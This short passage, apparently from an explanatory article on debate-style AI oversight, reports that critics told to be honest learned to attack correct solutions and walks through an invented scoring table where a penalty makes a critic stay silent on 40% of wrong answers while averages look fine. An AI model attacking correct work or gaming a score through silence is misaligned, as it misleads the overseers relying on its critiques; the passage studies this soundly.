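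The measure also depends on models following instructions to argue honestly or dishonestly. In the DeepMind experiment, solvers told to give wrong answers learned during training to give right ones, and critics told to be honest learned to attack correct solutions. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues acknowledge that their results assume models can simulate honest and dishonest behaviour reasonably well.

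A developer could adapt the idea by comparing the critic's average scores for valid and false challenges. Suppose a successful challenge earns 1 point, a failed one loses 0.5 and silence earns nothing. In the invented table, the penalty lowers the average score for a valid challenge from 0.80 to 0.78 and for a false one from 0.25 to -0.05. False challenges now score worse than silence, while valid ones score almost as well as before. But these averages cover only the challenges the critic made, so they don't show that it now ignores 40% of the wrong answers.
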